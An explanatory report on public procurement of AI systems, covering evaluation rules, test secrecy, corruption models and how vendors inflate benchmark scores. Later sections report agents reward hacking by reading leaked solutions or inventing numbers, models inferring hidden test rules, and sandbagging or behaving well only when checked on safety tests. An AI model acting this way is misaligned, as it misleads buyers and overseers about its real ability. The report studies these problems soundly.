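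The case arose under an older directive, but the law firm Mills & Reeve, in *Contracting authority evaluation methodology*, considers its principles still relevant because the current directive changed little on this point. According to Bevan Brittan's *Disclosure of evaluation methodology in public procurements*, the Advocate General, who advises the Court, had proposed a different rule that would let a method affect the weights as long as the buyer disclosed it.

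The Court's rule is hard to apply, since almost any method changes how much influence a criterion has. Stilger and colleagues showed that changing just the price formula can change the winner while the nominal weights stay the same. If the rule protected effective weights, which depend on the bids, hardly any formula would comply. It makes more sense as a ban on methods that predictably compress the scores on one criterion, as a three-grade scale does. Beyond that, there are few if any rules on which method a buyer must use, as Manunza (2018) observes in *Achieving a sustainable and just society through public procurement*.

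A buyer therefore has good reason to publish its formula even when it doesn't have to. Vendors can then see what it takes to earn a point, and the losers have less reason to be suspicious. Part of the dispute in the Korean contest was about whether the teams had understood how the ministry would convert index scores into points.

### How secret the test can be

No express rule makes a buyer reveal test items before the competition, but a secret test can break the rules on criteria and weights. Suppose 5 per cent of the benefits agency's letters are handwritten but 60 of its 100 test letters are. Much of the accuracy score would then depend on reading handwriting. A losing vendor could argue that the agency had applied a criterion it never announced, which the European Court of Justice does not allow. The agency can meet this objection by publishing the mix of letters in the test and keeping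 only the letters themselves secret.

Test items can also leak during the competition. Under the rewritten US rules, an agency that negotiates must tell each vendor still in the running about any significant weakness in its bid, and then let the vendor revise the bid. Edwards recalls learning early in his career to tell vendors what was wrong but not how to fix it. If the agency tells Alder that its system misreads letters about appeals, Alder may fix the problem for all such letters or only for the ones in the test. The agency can tell which only by scoring the revised bid on new letters.

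Under rules proposed in June 2026, a US agency that reviews a protest itself could, in some cases, show the protesting vendor a redacted copy of the final technical evaluation of its bid and of the award decision. Schwabe expects this to help vendors decide whether they have a case. The disclosure could also expose test letters that the agency hoped to reuse, unless the agency redacts them.

It is less clear whether a buyer may mark down gaming that no criterion mentions. An explicit deduction for "tuning to the test" would be risky in Europe. The European Court of Justice has let buyers set the weights of sub-criteria after the deadline for bids, but only if doing so does not alter the published criteria, could not have affected how vendors prepared their bids, and does not discriminate against any vendor. A penalty for gaming would fail the second condition, because vendors that knew of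 it would have prepared differently.

An American agency has somewhat more discretion. GAO generally allows evaluators to consider matters that a stated criterion logically covers, even if the invitation does not name them. For example, it upheld NOAA's credit for the Gemini plan, although the request had not mentioned AI. By the same reasoning, an agency that scores accuracy on its own letters could probably disregard a benchmark result if it learned that the vendor had trained on the answers. It would be judging how well the result measures accuracy, which is a stated criterion.

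European buyers can get much the same result by checking evidence. Article 67 requires them to specify criteria that let them verify vendors' claims, and to verify those claims when in doubt. Sanchez-Graells's *A strange Scottish case on evaluation of tenders* discusses a 2016 case in which Boston Scientific challenged a competition that scored devices on how long they would last. The buyer had asked vendors to declare the figure but not to support it with evidence, and Boston Scientific doubted that its rivals' figures could be true. It argued that a buyer may not award points for an unsupported declaration. The same objection applies to benchmark scores that vendors declare without evidence.

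An explicit rule in the invitation is stronger than any of these arguments. If the agency defines accuracy as performance on letters the vendor has not seen, and states that it will reject any bid whose system was trained on test material, it does not need to interpret another criterion broadly to cover gaming.

### How disclosure limits favouritism

Part of the case for disclosure is practical. O'Reilly's *Establishing the Relative Importance of Evaluation Factors and Subfactors*, a chapter of a guide to US source selection, points out that disclosure makes the government more likely to get the proposals it wants and helps vendors decide what to emphasise and whether to bid. A small firm with an accurate but expensive system can avoid the cost of bidding if it knows that price carries 80 per cent of the weight.

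Disclosure also makes favouritism harder. *Competitive procurement with corruption* (Burguet and Che, 2004) models a buyer that cannot judge quality and relies on an evaluator who takes bribes. Two vendors each offer a quality, a price and a secret bribe, which only the winner pays. The evaluator can overstate the quality of one bid by up to some limit, and does so for the vendor offering the higher bribe if the overstatement is enough to make that vendor win.

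Suppose the evaluator can add the equivalent of $300,000 in quality, and consider three possible bids that offer the same real quality.

| Bid | Price | Bribe |
|---|---|---|
| A | $1.0m | none |
| B | $1.2m | $0.2m |
| C | $1.4m | $0.4m |

B beats A and C beats B, because in each case the evaluator's help more than offsets a price difference of $200,000. But A beats C, because the help cannot offset $400,000. Each bid in the table therefore loses to one of the others. A less efficient vendor can exploit this by varying its mix of price and bribe unpredictably, which makes it very expensive for the more efficient vendor to be sure of winning.

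The efficient vendor in this model always wins if the evaluator is honest. That vendor still wins if the evaluator can distort quality only slightly, and the buyer gains because the vendor bids more aggressively. If the evaluator can distort quality a lot, the efficient vendor sometimes loses and prices rise, so the buyer should give quality less weight relative to price. Wang (2020), in *Quality manipulation and limit corruption in competitive procurement*, reaches the same conclusion for an evaluator who also verifies the quality delivered.

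The value of disclosure depends on how much it limits an evaluator's ability to change a score without anyone noticing. Publishing the criteria and weights does little, because an evaluator can still call a mediocre demonstration excellent. Publishing the grading method does more, especially if the buyer keeps each system's output so that an auditor can grade it again. An automatic test with an answer key leaves the evaluator little room to inflate a score.

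However, a secret test gives an official something new to sell to bidders. Operation Ill Wind, a US investigation of defence procurement fraud in the 1980s, uncovered leaks of similar information. Officials had passed on crucial engineering requirements and rivals' bids, according to Burguet and Che. The investigation led to the conviction of 46 people and six companies.

In the earlier contest, two equally good vendors competed for a $1m profit. If a leak of test items lets one of them correct half of the ten errors it would otherwise make on 100 letters, it gains five points and its chance of winning rises from 50 to about 88 per cent. That makes the leak worth roughly $380,000 to that vendor. If the agency had published the letters, both vendors could have made the same corrections and neither would have gained an advantage, but the agency would have learned very little from the test.

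Keeping the test secret can favour an incumbent vendor even without corruption. A vendor that already processes the agency's post knows the usual forms, the common mistakes and the cases that worry caseworkers, so it can guess large parts of a secret test that its rivals cannot. Publishing a detailed description of the workload, with sample letters, reduces this advantage without revealing any test items.

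An official can still favour a vendor under a published rule by writing the rule to suit it. In Ill Wind, this sometimes took only a few lines requiring equipment that one company alone made. Chen looks for this sort of corruption in data on public tenders. More than two-thirds of the tenders had only three bidders, the minimum for a valid competition, and winners' scores were often abnormally far above those of the losers. Either pattern can have an innocent explanation, such as one vendor being much better. But publishing the rule at least lets rivals object to a suspicious requirement before they bid.

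### Announced and unannounced tests

The argument for keeping some of the criteria or tests secret is that vendors neglect whatever they know the buyer will not test. Lazear (2004), in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, compares the problem with catching speeding drivers. Drivers who know where the police are slow down only there, while drivers who don't know slow down everywhere or nowhere, depending on whether the expected fine exceeds the benefit of speeding. When there are few police, announcing their positions can therefore prevent more speeding than keeping them secret.

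Suppose the benefits agency receives 100 types of letter and can test 20 of them. A vendor earns a reward of 10 for each tested type that its system has mastered. If the agency does not say which types it will test, each type has a 20 per cent chance of being tested, so mastering one is worth 2 on average. If the agency announces the 20 types, mastering one of them is worth 10 and mastering any of the other 80 is worth nothing.

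| Cost of mastering one type | Types mastered, unannounced test | Types mastered, announced test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 |
| 3 | 0 | 20 |
| More than 10 | 0 | 0 |

In general, when the agency tests m of n types, with a reward K and a cost V, the announced test does better if (m/n)K < V < K, and the unannounced test does better if V < (m/n)K. At a cost of 3, the unannounced test would work if the agency tested more than 30 types or raised the reward above 15.

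The agency could also announce a shorter list and draw the test from it, an option Lazear also considers. If the agency announces that its 20 types will come from a list of 66, each type on the list is worth 200/66, or about 3.03. A vendor whose cost is 3 per type will then master all 66, compared with 20 under full disclosure and none under full secrecy. If the list had 67 types, each would be worth slightly less than 3 and the vendor would master none. A buyer that is unsure of vendors' costs should therefore keep its list well below the calculated limit.

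Lazear's argument for announcing a test supports disclosing the types of letter it will include, but not the letters themselves. A pupil who learns a fact because it is on the exam has still learned it, and announcing that the test will include appeals can likewise lead to real improvement. But releasing the actual appeal letters invites memorisation, and a system that has memorised a good summary of one claimant's letter is no better at summarising the next claimant's.

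AI vendors differ from pupils and drivers in other ways. Much of a general AI model's ability to summarise letters exists before any invitation appears, so covering one more ordinary type may take almost no extra work. This favours an unannounced test. Learning to handle a rare benefit or badly scanned handwriting may take much more work, in which case the agency does better to announce the test. In the model of pupils and drivers, each type is also a separate piece of work, but training an AI on one type of letter usually helps with others.

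A school wants every pupil to learn, but the agency will use only the winner's system. Suppose one vendor can master a type at a cost of 1 and another at a cost of 3. An unannounced test leads the first to master all 100 types and the second to give up. That might be a poor result for a school, but the agency gets an excellent system. Competition is weaker, however, so the first vendor can charge more once it knows that its rival is no threat.

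Secret tests work better with a few serious vendors than with many, because the value of a better score depends on the other bids. With ten equally good vendors instead of two, one more point adds only a little over half as much to a vendor's chance of winning. If the reward for mastering a type fell in the same proportion, an unannounced type would be worth about 1.1 instead of 2, and a vendor whose preparation costs 1.5 would stop preparing for it.

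### Keeping the weights uncertain

A buyer might instead announce what it will test but leave the weights uncertain. Published weights can attract gaming. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, cite the U.S. News law school rankings, which had published weights. Some schools cut their full-time intake to raise median test scores, and some created make-work jobs for their own graduates to raise the employment rate.

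The three economists study a worker, here a vendor, with two tasks, such as improving a system on typed and on handwritten letters. One task is harder for the vendor, but only the vendor knows which. The buyer wants both done, but if it rewards them equally, the vendor works only on the easier one. Since the buyer doesn't know which task to pay more for, no choice of simple contracts with known weights will get every vendor to work on both.

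Now suppose that a coin toss, made after the work, decides which task counts. A vendor that dislikes risk will do some of each, so that it earns something either way. If the harder task costs λ times as much effort and the reward is β for each unit of performance on the task that counts, the difference between the effort spent on the two is

ln(λ) / (rβ),

where r measures how much the vendor dislikes risk. With a harder task that costs 20 per cent more and a reward of 1, a vendor with r = 4 divides its effort 55 to 45. With r = 1 the split is 71 to 29. At about 0.4 or below, the vendor spends nothing on the harder task and the coin toss achieves nothing.

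The buyer must pay the vendor for bearing the extra risk, so uncertain weights can beat known ones only if the buyer doesn't know which task the vendor finds easier, the vendor dislikes risk enough to spread its effort, and the buyer values balance more than the vendor values specialising. Ederer and colleagues show that, if the buyer values balance enough, uncertain weights do beat known ones in any of three cases: the vendor finds the tasks almost equally easy; it strongly dislikes risk and performance is measured precisely; or measurement errors are very small or affect both tasks alike.

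The first condition generally holds for AI vendors, which know their own systems far better than the buyer does. The second is doubtful for the largest vendors, because a company with thousands of customers can treat one contract as a small gamble, while a start-up that depends on the contract has more reason to hedge.

The bigger problem is that in their model a single worker is paid more for doing more, whereas in a competition only one vendor wins. Suppose each of four vendors can add 20 points of improvement, split between typed and handwritten letters as it likes, and a coin toss decides which kind counts. If all four split evenly, each has a 25 per cent chance of winning. If one of them instead puts all 20 points into typed letters, its chance rises to 50 per cent, because it wins whenever typed letters count. Uncertain weights in this case encourage vendors to specialise, which is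 the opposite of what the buyer wanted. With published equal weights and no measurement error, a vendor would gain nothing by specialising, because its total would be 20 however it split the points.

The law also rules out most of this approach. A European buyer can publish a range of weights, and American vendors are often told the criteria's relative importance only in words, but neither arrangement allows a random choice between two very different sets of weights. Ederer and colleagues found that the buyer does at least as well as with a random choice if it picks the weights after seeing the worker's performance, since the worker then expects it to favour whatever the worker neglected. In a public competition, that would let an official choose the weights that make a friend win, which disclosure rules exist partly to prevent.

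Drawing test letters at random avoids most of these difficulties. The agency can publish equal weights for typed and handwritten letters, say that it will test 100 of each, and keep the letters themselves secret. A vendor then knows how much each kind counts and gains nothing from betting on one kind. The draw still exposes the vendor to some risk, but much less than a coin toss that can make half its work worthless.

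### Vendors that are already preparing for other tests

Both theories assume that the buyer's test is the vendor's only reason to prepare. AI developers also train their models to do well on public benchmarks, which influence many customers, before any particular invitation appears. If the benefits agency scores vendors on a well-known benchmark, it gains almost nothing by keeping its choice secret, because vendors will have prepared for that benchmark anyway.

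A vendor's work on public benchmarks can help a buyer that tests what those benchmarks leave out. Suppose, in Lazear's example, that a vendor has already mastered 40 of the 100 types by working on public benchmarks, and that mastering each of the other 60 would cost 3. If the agency draws an unannounced test of 20 types from all 100, the vendor still does no further preparation. But if the agency announces that it will draw all 20 from the 60 types that the benchmarks don't cover, mastering each of those types is worth 200/60, or 3.33, so the vendor masters them all.

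This works only if the vendor has mastered the 40 types and not merely learned to score well on the benchmarks that cover them. The agency would be wise to test a few of those types as well, even though each one it adds weakens the incentive to prepare for the others.

A single purchase is also unlikely to change how a large developer trains its main model. The agency's choice to publish or hide its test will mostly affect the work done for that bid, such as the instructions given to the model, the documents it can search and the screens that caseworkers see. A small vendor that builds its whole product for public agencies may respond much more. Keeping test letters secret protects the agency against tuning to its own test, but it cannot undo tuning to public benchmarks done before the agency decided to buy.

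## How vendors can raise benchmark scores without doing better work

Vendors that bid for the benefits agency's contract will probably quote public benchmark scores earned before the agency decided to buy anything. Some of those points may come from preparing for the benchmark instead of improving the product. In *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) reviewed 257 papers on evaluating language software, published between 1981 and 2024, and listed 22 recurring concerns, including training on test data and overfitting to leaderboards. Newer studies have begun to measure how many points some kinds of preparation add.

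### Test questions in the training data

Developers train language models on text from much of the web, and many benchmarks are on the web too, often with their answers. If test questions or answers end up in the training data, which researchers call contamination, the model may recall an answer instead of working it out. This can happen unintentionally, because people quote, translate and reword test questions on sites that developers copy wholesale.

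Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, used results from an experiment in which other researchers had deliberately contaminated dozens of copies of a small model, Llama 2. They compared each copy's accuracy on the original questions with its accuracy on reworded ones, and subtracted the same gap for the untouched model. Training on the test questions produced an average gap of 18.7 percentage points, and a single pass through the questions produced a gap of 6.2 points. Copies trained only on the benchmark's official practice questions showed no gap. Copies trained on the reworded test, which had memorised the rewording, also showed no gap, and only newly written questions revealed their contamination.

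A more direct check is to let a model keep writing after it answers a test question. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) did this with four base models (models not yet trained to act as assistants), giving each a few solved questions and a new one to answer. A model that has never seen the test will usually go on to invent more questions. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base instead wrote out the test's next real questions, in order and with their answers, and in one case reproduced a spelling mistake from the original. The paper counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it together with the reference answer. By that measure, 96 per cent of HumanEval, a programming test, had leaked into ERNIE, against 9 per cent for DeepSeek's base model.

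They then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, giving no credit for leaked questions.

| Base model | Original average | No credit for leaked questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 | 16.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 | 5.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 | 1.5 |

ERNIE falls from first to last, but the recalculation assumes that it would have got every leaked question wrong without seeing it first. That is harsh, since many are school mathematics and simple programming. The 16.6 points are therefore the most the detected leaks can have added. Suppose all four models could have answered the same share of their leaked questions unaided. ERNIE would come last if that share were below about 52 per cent, but still first if it were above about 65 per cent. Leaks the strict count missed, such as reworded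 questions, would count further against ERNIE.

### OpenAI's case against SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after engineers screened out faulty problems from an earlier version. For about a year and a half, AI developers commonly used it to show how well their models could program. It consists of 500 problems that users had reported in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code as it stood before the repair, then writes a change. It passes if the change satisfies automatic tests that the model cannot see. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and urged other developers to do the same (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

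OpenAI had audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of these problems, or about 82, which is 16 per cent of the 500 in the whole benchmark. In 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution, such as a function name that the problem description never mentions. In 18.8 per cent, they checked for features that nobody had asked for, and the other 5.1 per cent had assorted faults.

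Tests like these reject correct work, which by itself lowers scores. If the 82 problems really are close to impossible, a model that had not memorised the answers could hardly score above 84 per cent, and the best published score at the time was 80.9. But the flaws also favour models that have memorised the original fix, because they can reproduce the function name that the tests require. OpenAI's own GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning referred to a feature that the project introduced in a later release. Memorisation could account for up to 6.2 points of its score.

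OpenAI also had another model question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the problems. All three reproduced details of original fixes, some word for word. This is good evidence that each model's training data included some of the answers. It doesn't show how many points any of them gained, because OpenAI published selected examples rather than a count.

OpenAI competes with the other two companies on this benchmark, so it is not a neutral judge. Still, it reported the fault in its own model first, and Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests of models, labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

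SWE-bench Pro, the replacement that OpenAI recommended, soon needed repairs as well. By October, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) had repaired or removed 480 of its 731 tasks. The best system solved 99.4 per cent of the 642 tasks in the new version. A benchmark on which several leading vendors score close to 100 would have almost no effective weight in a choice between them.

### Training for the format of a test

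A vendor can also train a model on tasks that resemble a benchmark's without using any of its questions, as people in the Korean AI industry accused Motif of doing. The model may learn which details the test's graders usually check, or how the test words its instructions. Some of what it learns is ordinary skill that will benefit a buyer, so it is hard to measure how much of a higher score comes from gaming.

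One way to check for inflated scores is to change familiar tasks slightly. MaxxBench takes 89 programming tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark and alters a requirement or the starting code, for instance by asking for lowercase file names. A programmer who could do the original tasks should manage most of the altered ones. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8 per cent on the original tasks to 62.5 per cent on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8 to 68.0 per cent.

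*TestJack* (2026) reports that DeepSWE's tasks were written from scratch and that the first version dates from June 2026. If the drops come from tuning, a new public test lost much of its value within about five months. Tuning may not explain all of the drops, since an altered task can also be harder than the original, and the comparison included no model known to be untuned.

### Testing many versions and publishing the best

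Chatbot Arena is a website where anyone can ask a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site calculates scores from the votes by giving each model a strength π and setting the chance that model A beats model B at π_A/(π_A + π_B). A 100-point lead over another model means winning about 64 per cent of the votes between them. Because people can ask whatever they like, there is no fixed list of answers to memorise.

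*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes other ways to gain points. It covers 2 million votes and 243 models between January 2024 and April 2025. The site had let some developers test several unreleased versions of a model at once and publish the score of only one. By the researchers' count, Meta tested 27 private versions in the three months before it released its Llama 4 models, and 16 more on the site's separate leaderboard for images. Google tested 10 in that period, and academic laboratories tested none.

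A developer that tests several versions and publishes the best one gains some points by luck alone, as does a vendor that submits the best of ten runs. Singh and colleagues simulated this effect, but their figures for its size conflict. They report a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in a summary and about 50 points for 20 versions in the main text, even though adding versions can only raise the maximum.

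Their trials on the real site are more informative. They entered the same model twice under different names, and it scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models scoring in between. Two different versions of a larger model, both candidates for release, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Each comparison is a single pair with wide margins of error, so the results show that the choice of version can affect the score, but not how much it usually does.

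A developer that tests private versions also receives more of the questions that people ask on the site. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights had together received 30 per cent. The questions are useful because people repeat them. Of those asked in December 2024, 7.3 per cent were asked again word for word in January.

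The researchers trained three copies of a small model to see what a developer could gain from such data. The copies differed only in the share of training examples that came from the site.

| Share of training data from the site | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions taken from the site, and another AI model judges whether the answers beat a rival's. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Training on the data more than doubled the ArenaHard win rate but did not improve the MMLU score. This is one of the clearest measurements of training for a test's format, although the model may have improved at something users want that MMLU doesn't cover.

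Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they say the study grew out of their own experience submitting models.

In its reply, Arena, as the site's operators now call themselves, denied giving anyone special treatment. It said its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and any developer could submit as many versions as the site had capacity for. By its count, it had tested nine for Cohere in early 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. It objected that the simulated gains depended on a spread of scores the researchers had picked arbitrarily. By its own analysis, a developer that tests 50 versions gains about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the gain fades as new votes come in. It attributed the difference between the two identical entries to ordinary statistical noise, and pointed out that ArenaHard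 uses an AI judge rather than human votes. It also argued that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

Separating luck from real differences between versions resolves much of the dispute over size. Arena's 11 points, which would turn an even contest into 51.6 per cent of the votes, are luck, and fresh votes remove them. A version that voters truly prefer will keep its lead, which may be much more than 11 points. Whether that lead helps a buyer depends on how closely the buyer's needs match the preferences of the website's visitors. An agency that wants a general assistant for its staff may gain something from it, but the benefits agency would not learn whether its summaries invent facts.

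Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was disappointed that Arena's first public response did not address the practice of picking the best of dozens of versions and leaving the other scores unpublished. Arena's longer reply partly addressed this. It said that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, Arena would mark the score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. That rule would have applied to Meta, which tested 27 versions, but not to Google, which tested 10.

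Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) write in *In Benchmarks We Trust ... Or Not?* that Meta's private testing of Llama 4 blurred the distinction between the model the company released and the version that did best on the leaderboard. A buyer that relies on such a score may be paying for a different model from the one that was scored, and collecting more votes cannot solve that problem.

### Favourable prompts, tools and computing budgets

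A score depends on the model and on the instructions, tools and computing power it can use. Gevers and colleagues cite an experiment in which small changes to how questions were presented moved models up or down by as many as eight places on MMLU. For agents, the tools can matter a great deal. Reiter (2025) reports that the researcher Alejandro Cuadron ran OpenAI's o1 model on SWE-bench Verified and got a much lower score than the company had reported, because OpenAI had used a setup that favoured its model. Reiter thinks the setup was perhaps justifiable but made comparisons with other systems meaningless.

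The computing needed for a high score can cost more than the prize is worth to most vendors. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 110 studies by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues for the European Commission, cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing for a high score on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning. Such a score is real, but the benefits agency learns little from it if the bid price covers only a few cents of computing per letter.

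Buyers can seldom tell which settings produced a published score. In *EVALUATION CARDS*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results and found that 96.5 per cent of the model and benchmark combinations lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. In 180 cases where both the developer and a third party had reported a score, the third parties disclosed 16.6 per cent of the basic settings and the developers disclosed none.

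When several organisations had tested a model on the same measure, their results differed by more than 5 per cent in 94 of 181 cases. With this much variation, a vendor can often find a respectable setup that adds a few points to its score. The differences don't show that anyone gamed half the results, because two careful testers with different tools will also disagree.

### Passing the grader without doing the task

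Suppose an automatic grader checks whether each summary of a letter mentions the right claimant, benefit and date. A system that lists every name, benefit and date in the letter will pass, but its summaries will be useless to a caseworker. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks, calls such behaviour reward hacking and defines it as pursuing the measured score without doing the intended work.

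Agents have more opportunities to game a benchmark than models that only answer questions, because they can search files and run commands. *Maco-RL* (2026), which presents a method for training agents, reports that its own model looked up official solutions left in the test environment, including on SWE-bench Verified. The team removed the material. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that invented a number to make its result match a clue about the answer.

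Publishing a score that includes such passes is gaming even if the vendor neither wanted the shortcuts nor knew about them.

How much a vendor can gain this way depends on how well the test's makers have closed its loopholes. On a benchmark with 500 tasks, each undeserved pass adds 0.2 percentage points to the score. Finding these passes takes a lot of work. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) used an AI model to help review all 1,300 runs in its audit and give each a suspicion score between 0 and 1. Dan and colleagues went further for SWE-Bench Pro V2, cutting the agents off from the internet and grading every change again in a clean copy of the software.

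Undeserved passes and failures can also occur without a shortcut, when the grader checks for something other than what the instructions specify, as OpenAI found in its audit.

### Choosing which benchmarks to report

A vendor that has run many benchmarks can publish only the ones on which it did well. Suppose two vendors' models are equally good overall, but the difference between their scores varies from one benchmark to the next with a standard deviation of 3 points. If one vendor runs 20 benchmarks and reports its best five, it will appear to be about 3.6 points ahead on average, even though every score it reports is accurate.

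Readers can rarely tell which benchmark results are missing because a vendor left them out. The collection by Reuel and colleagues covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks but has results for only about 1.4 per cent of the possible combinations. Most of the gaps must be innocent, since nobody would run every old model on every test, so a suspicious gap does not stand out. In 98.2 per cent of the combinations with a result, only one party had reported it. A buyer that names the benchmarks in its invitation stops vendors from choosing which results to report, though they may still choose whether to bid.

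### Models that recognise a test

A model may also notice that it is taking a test and behave differently. Some evidence comes from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of computer tasks with hidden grading rules. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach but does not specify the range of each voice. When researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it included the four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that, while solving tasks normally, the model stated rules it had not received on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the previous model, Kimi K3.

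The same paper cites an earlier audit in which the model kept applying a remembered rule after researchers had edited the task to contradict it. Good guessing doesn't easily explain this, and on a real job it would be a mistake. Guessing may still explain other cases, since a trained musician would also know the usual vocal ranges, and a better model may guess hidden rules correctly more often.

The points that recognition adds on an ordinary ability test are hard to separate from those added by contamination. Eriksson and colleagues also mention developers programming a model to do worse on a test than it could. This would help a vendor only where a low score is an advantage, such as on a test of dangerous abilities. Recognition is likely to matter more in safety tests, where a model can gain by behaving well only while someone is checking.

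### Whether fresh tests change the ranking

A system whose score drops on new questions may still be the best one. Researchers have rebuilt well-known image-recognition tests with new pictures, and others have compared the public and hidden results of data-science contests. They found that scores fell on new data but rankings stayed largely the same.

Xiao and Cheng found much the same for language models. They ranked 47 public models on 3,691 questions from four benchmarks and again on reworded versions. The rank correlation was 0.997, where 1 means an identical order, and no model moved more than three places. With newly written questions, the correlation was 0.972. The method can detect a distorted ranking, because when they added two heavily contaminated models to one of the rankings, one fell 10 places and the other 17 after the questions were reworded. Contamination was mostly even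 among the public models, so it raised their scores by similar amounts.

The result is less reassuring for a buyer than it sounds. If neighbouring models in a list of 47 swapped places in pairs, the first with the second and the third with the fourth, the correlation would still be 0.997. A buyer usually has to choose between a few vendors that are close together, which is when a small distortion matters. The models in the study also date from 2024 or earlier, and the four benchmarks are older still.

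Contamination can reverse a ranking when it affects some models more than others. *CoEval* (2026) made a very small model memorise 200 public science questions and compared it with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, first on those questions and then on 100 new ones.

| Model | Public questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Small model after memorising | 100% | 74% |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.5% | 81% |
| Small model before memorising | 62.5% | 53% |

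The small model leads on the public questions but trails on the new ones. The last row shows why a drop on a fresh test should not be attributed entirely to gaming. The small model did almost ten points worse on the new questions before it had memorised anything, so only about 16 points of its later 26-point drop came from memorisation. Xiao and Cheng found the same problem on one benchmark, where rewording the questions made them harder and lowered uncontaminated models' scores by about 21 points.

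For agents, the evidence on rankings is thin and mixed. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) collects published comparisons of public and hidden tests. The rank correlation was 0.69 across 20 entries in a comparison on planning, and −0.13 across 13 entries in one on carrying out tasks. With so few entries, the true value of the second correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.64 to 0.45. Recent studies therefore agree with the older ones about large groups of older language models, but not clearly about agents, which many buyers now want.

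*How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) reports a correlation of up to 0.70 between Chatbot Arena and a private test built from new scientific papers. But the two measure different things, so their rankings could differ even if nobody gamed either.

Inflating every vendor's score by the same amount does little harm to a buyer that needs only a ranking, but it can do a lot of harm to one that needs to know the true accuracy. If the benefits agency receives 5,000 letters a week and believes a score of 95 per cent, it will plan for 250 faulty summaries a week. If the true accuracy is 85 per cent, there will be 750, and the agency will have too few caseworkers to catch them. The same inflation can also lift a weak system such as Dogwood's over a pass mark.

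### Gaming for publicity and gaming for a contract

There is almost no evidence that an AI vendor has gamed a test for a particular contract. The measured cases above all concern public benchmarks, where a high score attracts customers, press coverage and investors. None of the studies looked at a test that a buyer had set or linked the gaming to a particular purchase. The accusation against Motif comes closest, but it concerned a public index and nobody proved it.

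The lack of evidence does not show that such gaming is rare. Buyers seldom publish vendors' test results or repeat the tests on fresh material after the award, so a gamed bid would usually leave no public trace. Still, gaming may be less common on agency tests than on public benchmarks. Contamination is hardly possible if the agency writes its own test and keeps the test letters secret, and vendors have far more reason to prepare for a benchmark whose results thousands of customers read than for a test that one agency uses once.

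Benchmark scores inflated for publicity can still affect who wins a contract if the buyer scores public benchmarks. In the first example, Birch beat Alder by 2.5 points out of 100. Suppose the benefits agency had given 20 of those points to a quoted benchmark score, and Alder's score was 13 points too high while Birch's was accurate. That would have added 2.6 points to Alder's total, slightly more than Birch's lead.

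## Why performance in use falls short of the demonstration

A system that scored well before the award may do worse in use. The gap is its performance before the purchase minus its performance in the buyer's own work. If Birch's system summarises 95 per cent of letters correctly in its demonstration and 76 per cent in its first month of use, the gap is 19 percentage points. The benefits agency could not conclude from this gap alone that Birch gamed the test, because several other causes can produce the same gap.

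### Five causes of one gap

The vendor may have gamed the demonstration by staging or selecting what the buyer saw. It may have picked letters its system handles well, or run the system at a high computing setting that it planned to lower after the award. This is easier when vendors run the tests out of the evaluators' sight, as they did in Ontario's purchase of AI note-takers for doctors. Tuning a system to a public benchmark is also gaming, and inflates its score in a similar way.

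The other four causes don't require the vendor to game the test. The test material may have been easier than the real work, or just different. Users may ignore the system, use it badly or spend the time it saves on checking its output. The vendor may change the model after the award. Or the test may have measured something other than what the buyer needed.

Suppose all five affect Birch's system.

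| Hypothetical step | Correct summaries | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration on letters that Birch chose | 95% | – |
| Random letters from the same batch | 92% | 3 |
| Handwriting and bad scans included, as in the real post | 87% | 5 |
| Birch's new model version | 85% | 2 |
| Caseworkers upload only the first page of long letters | 81% | 4 |
| A correct summary must also give the reply deadline | 76% | 5 |

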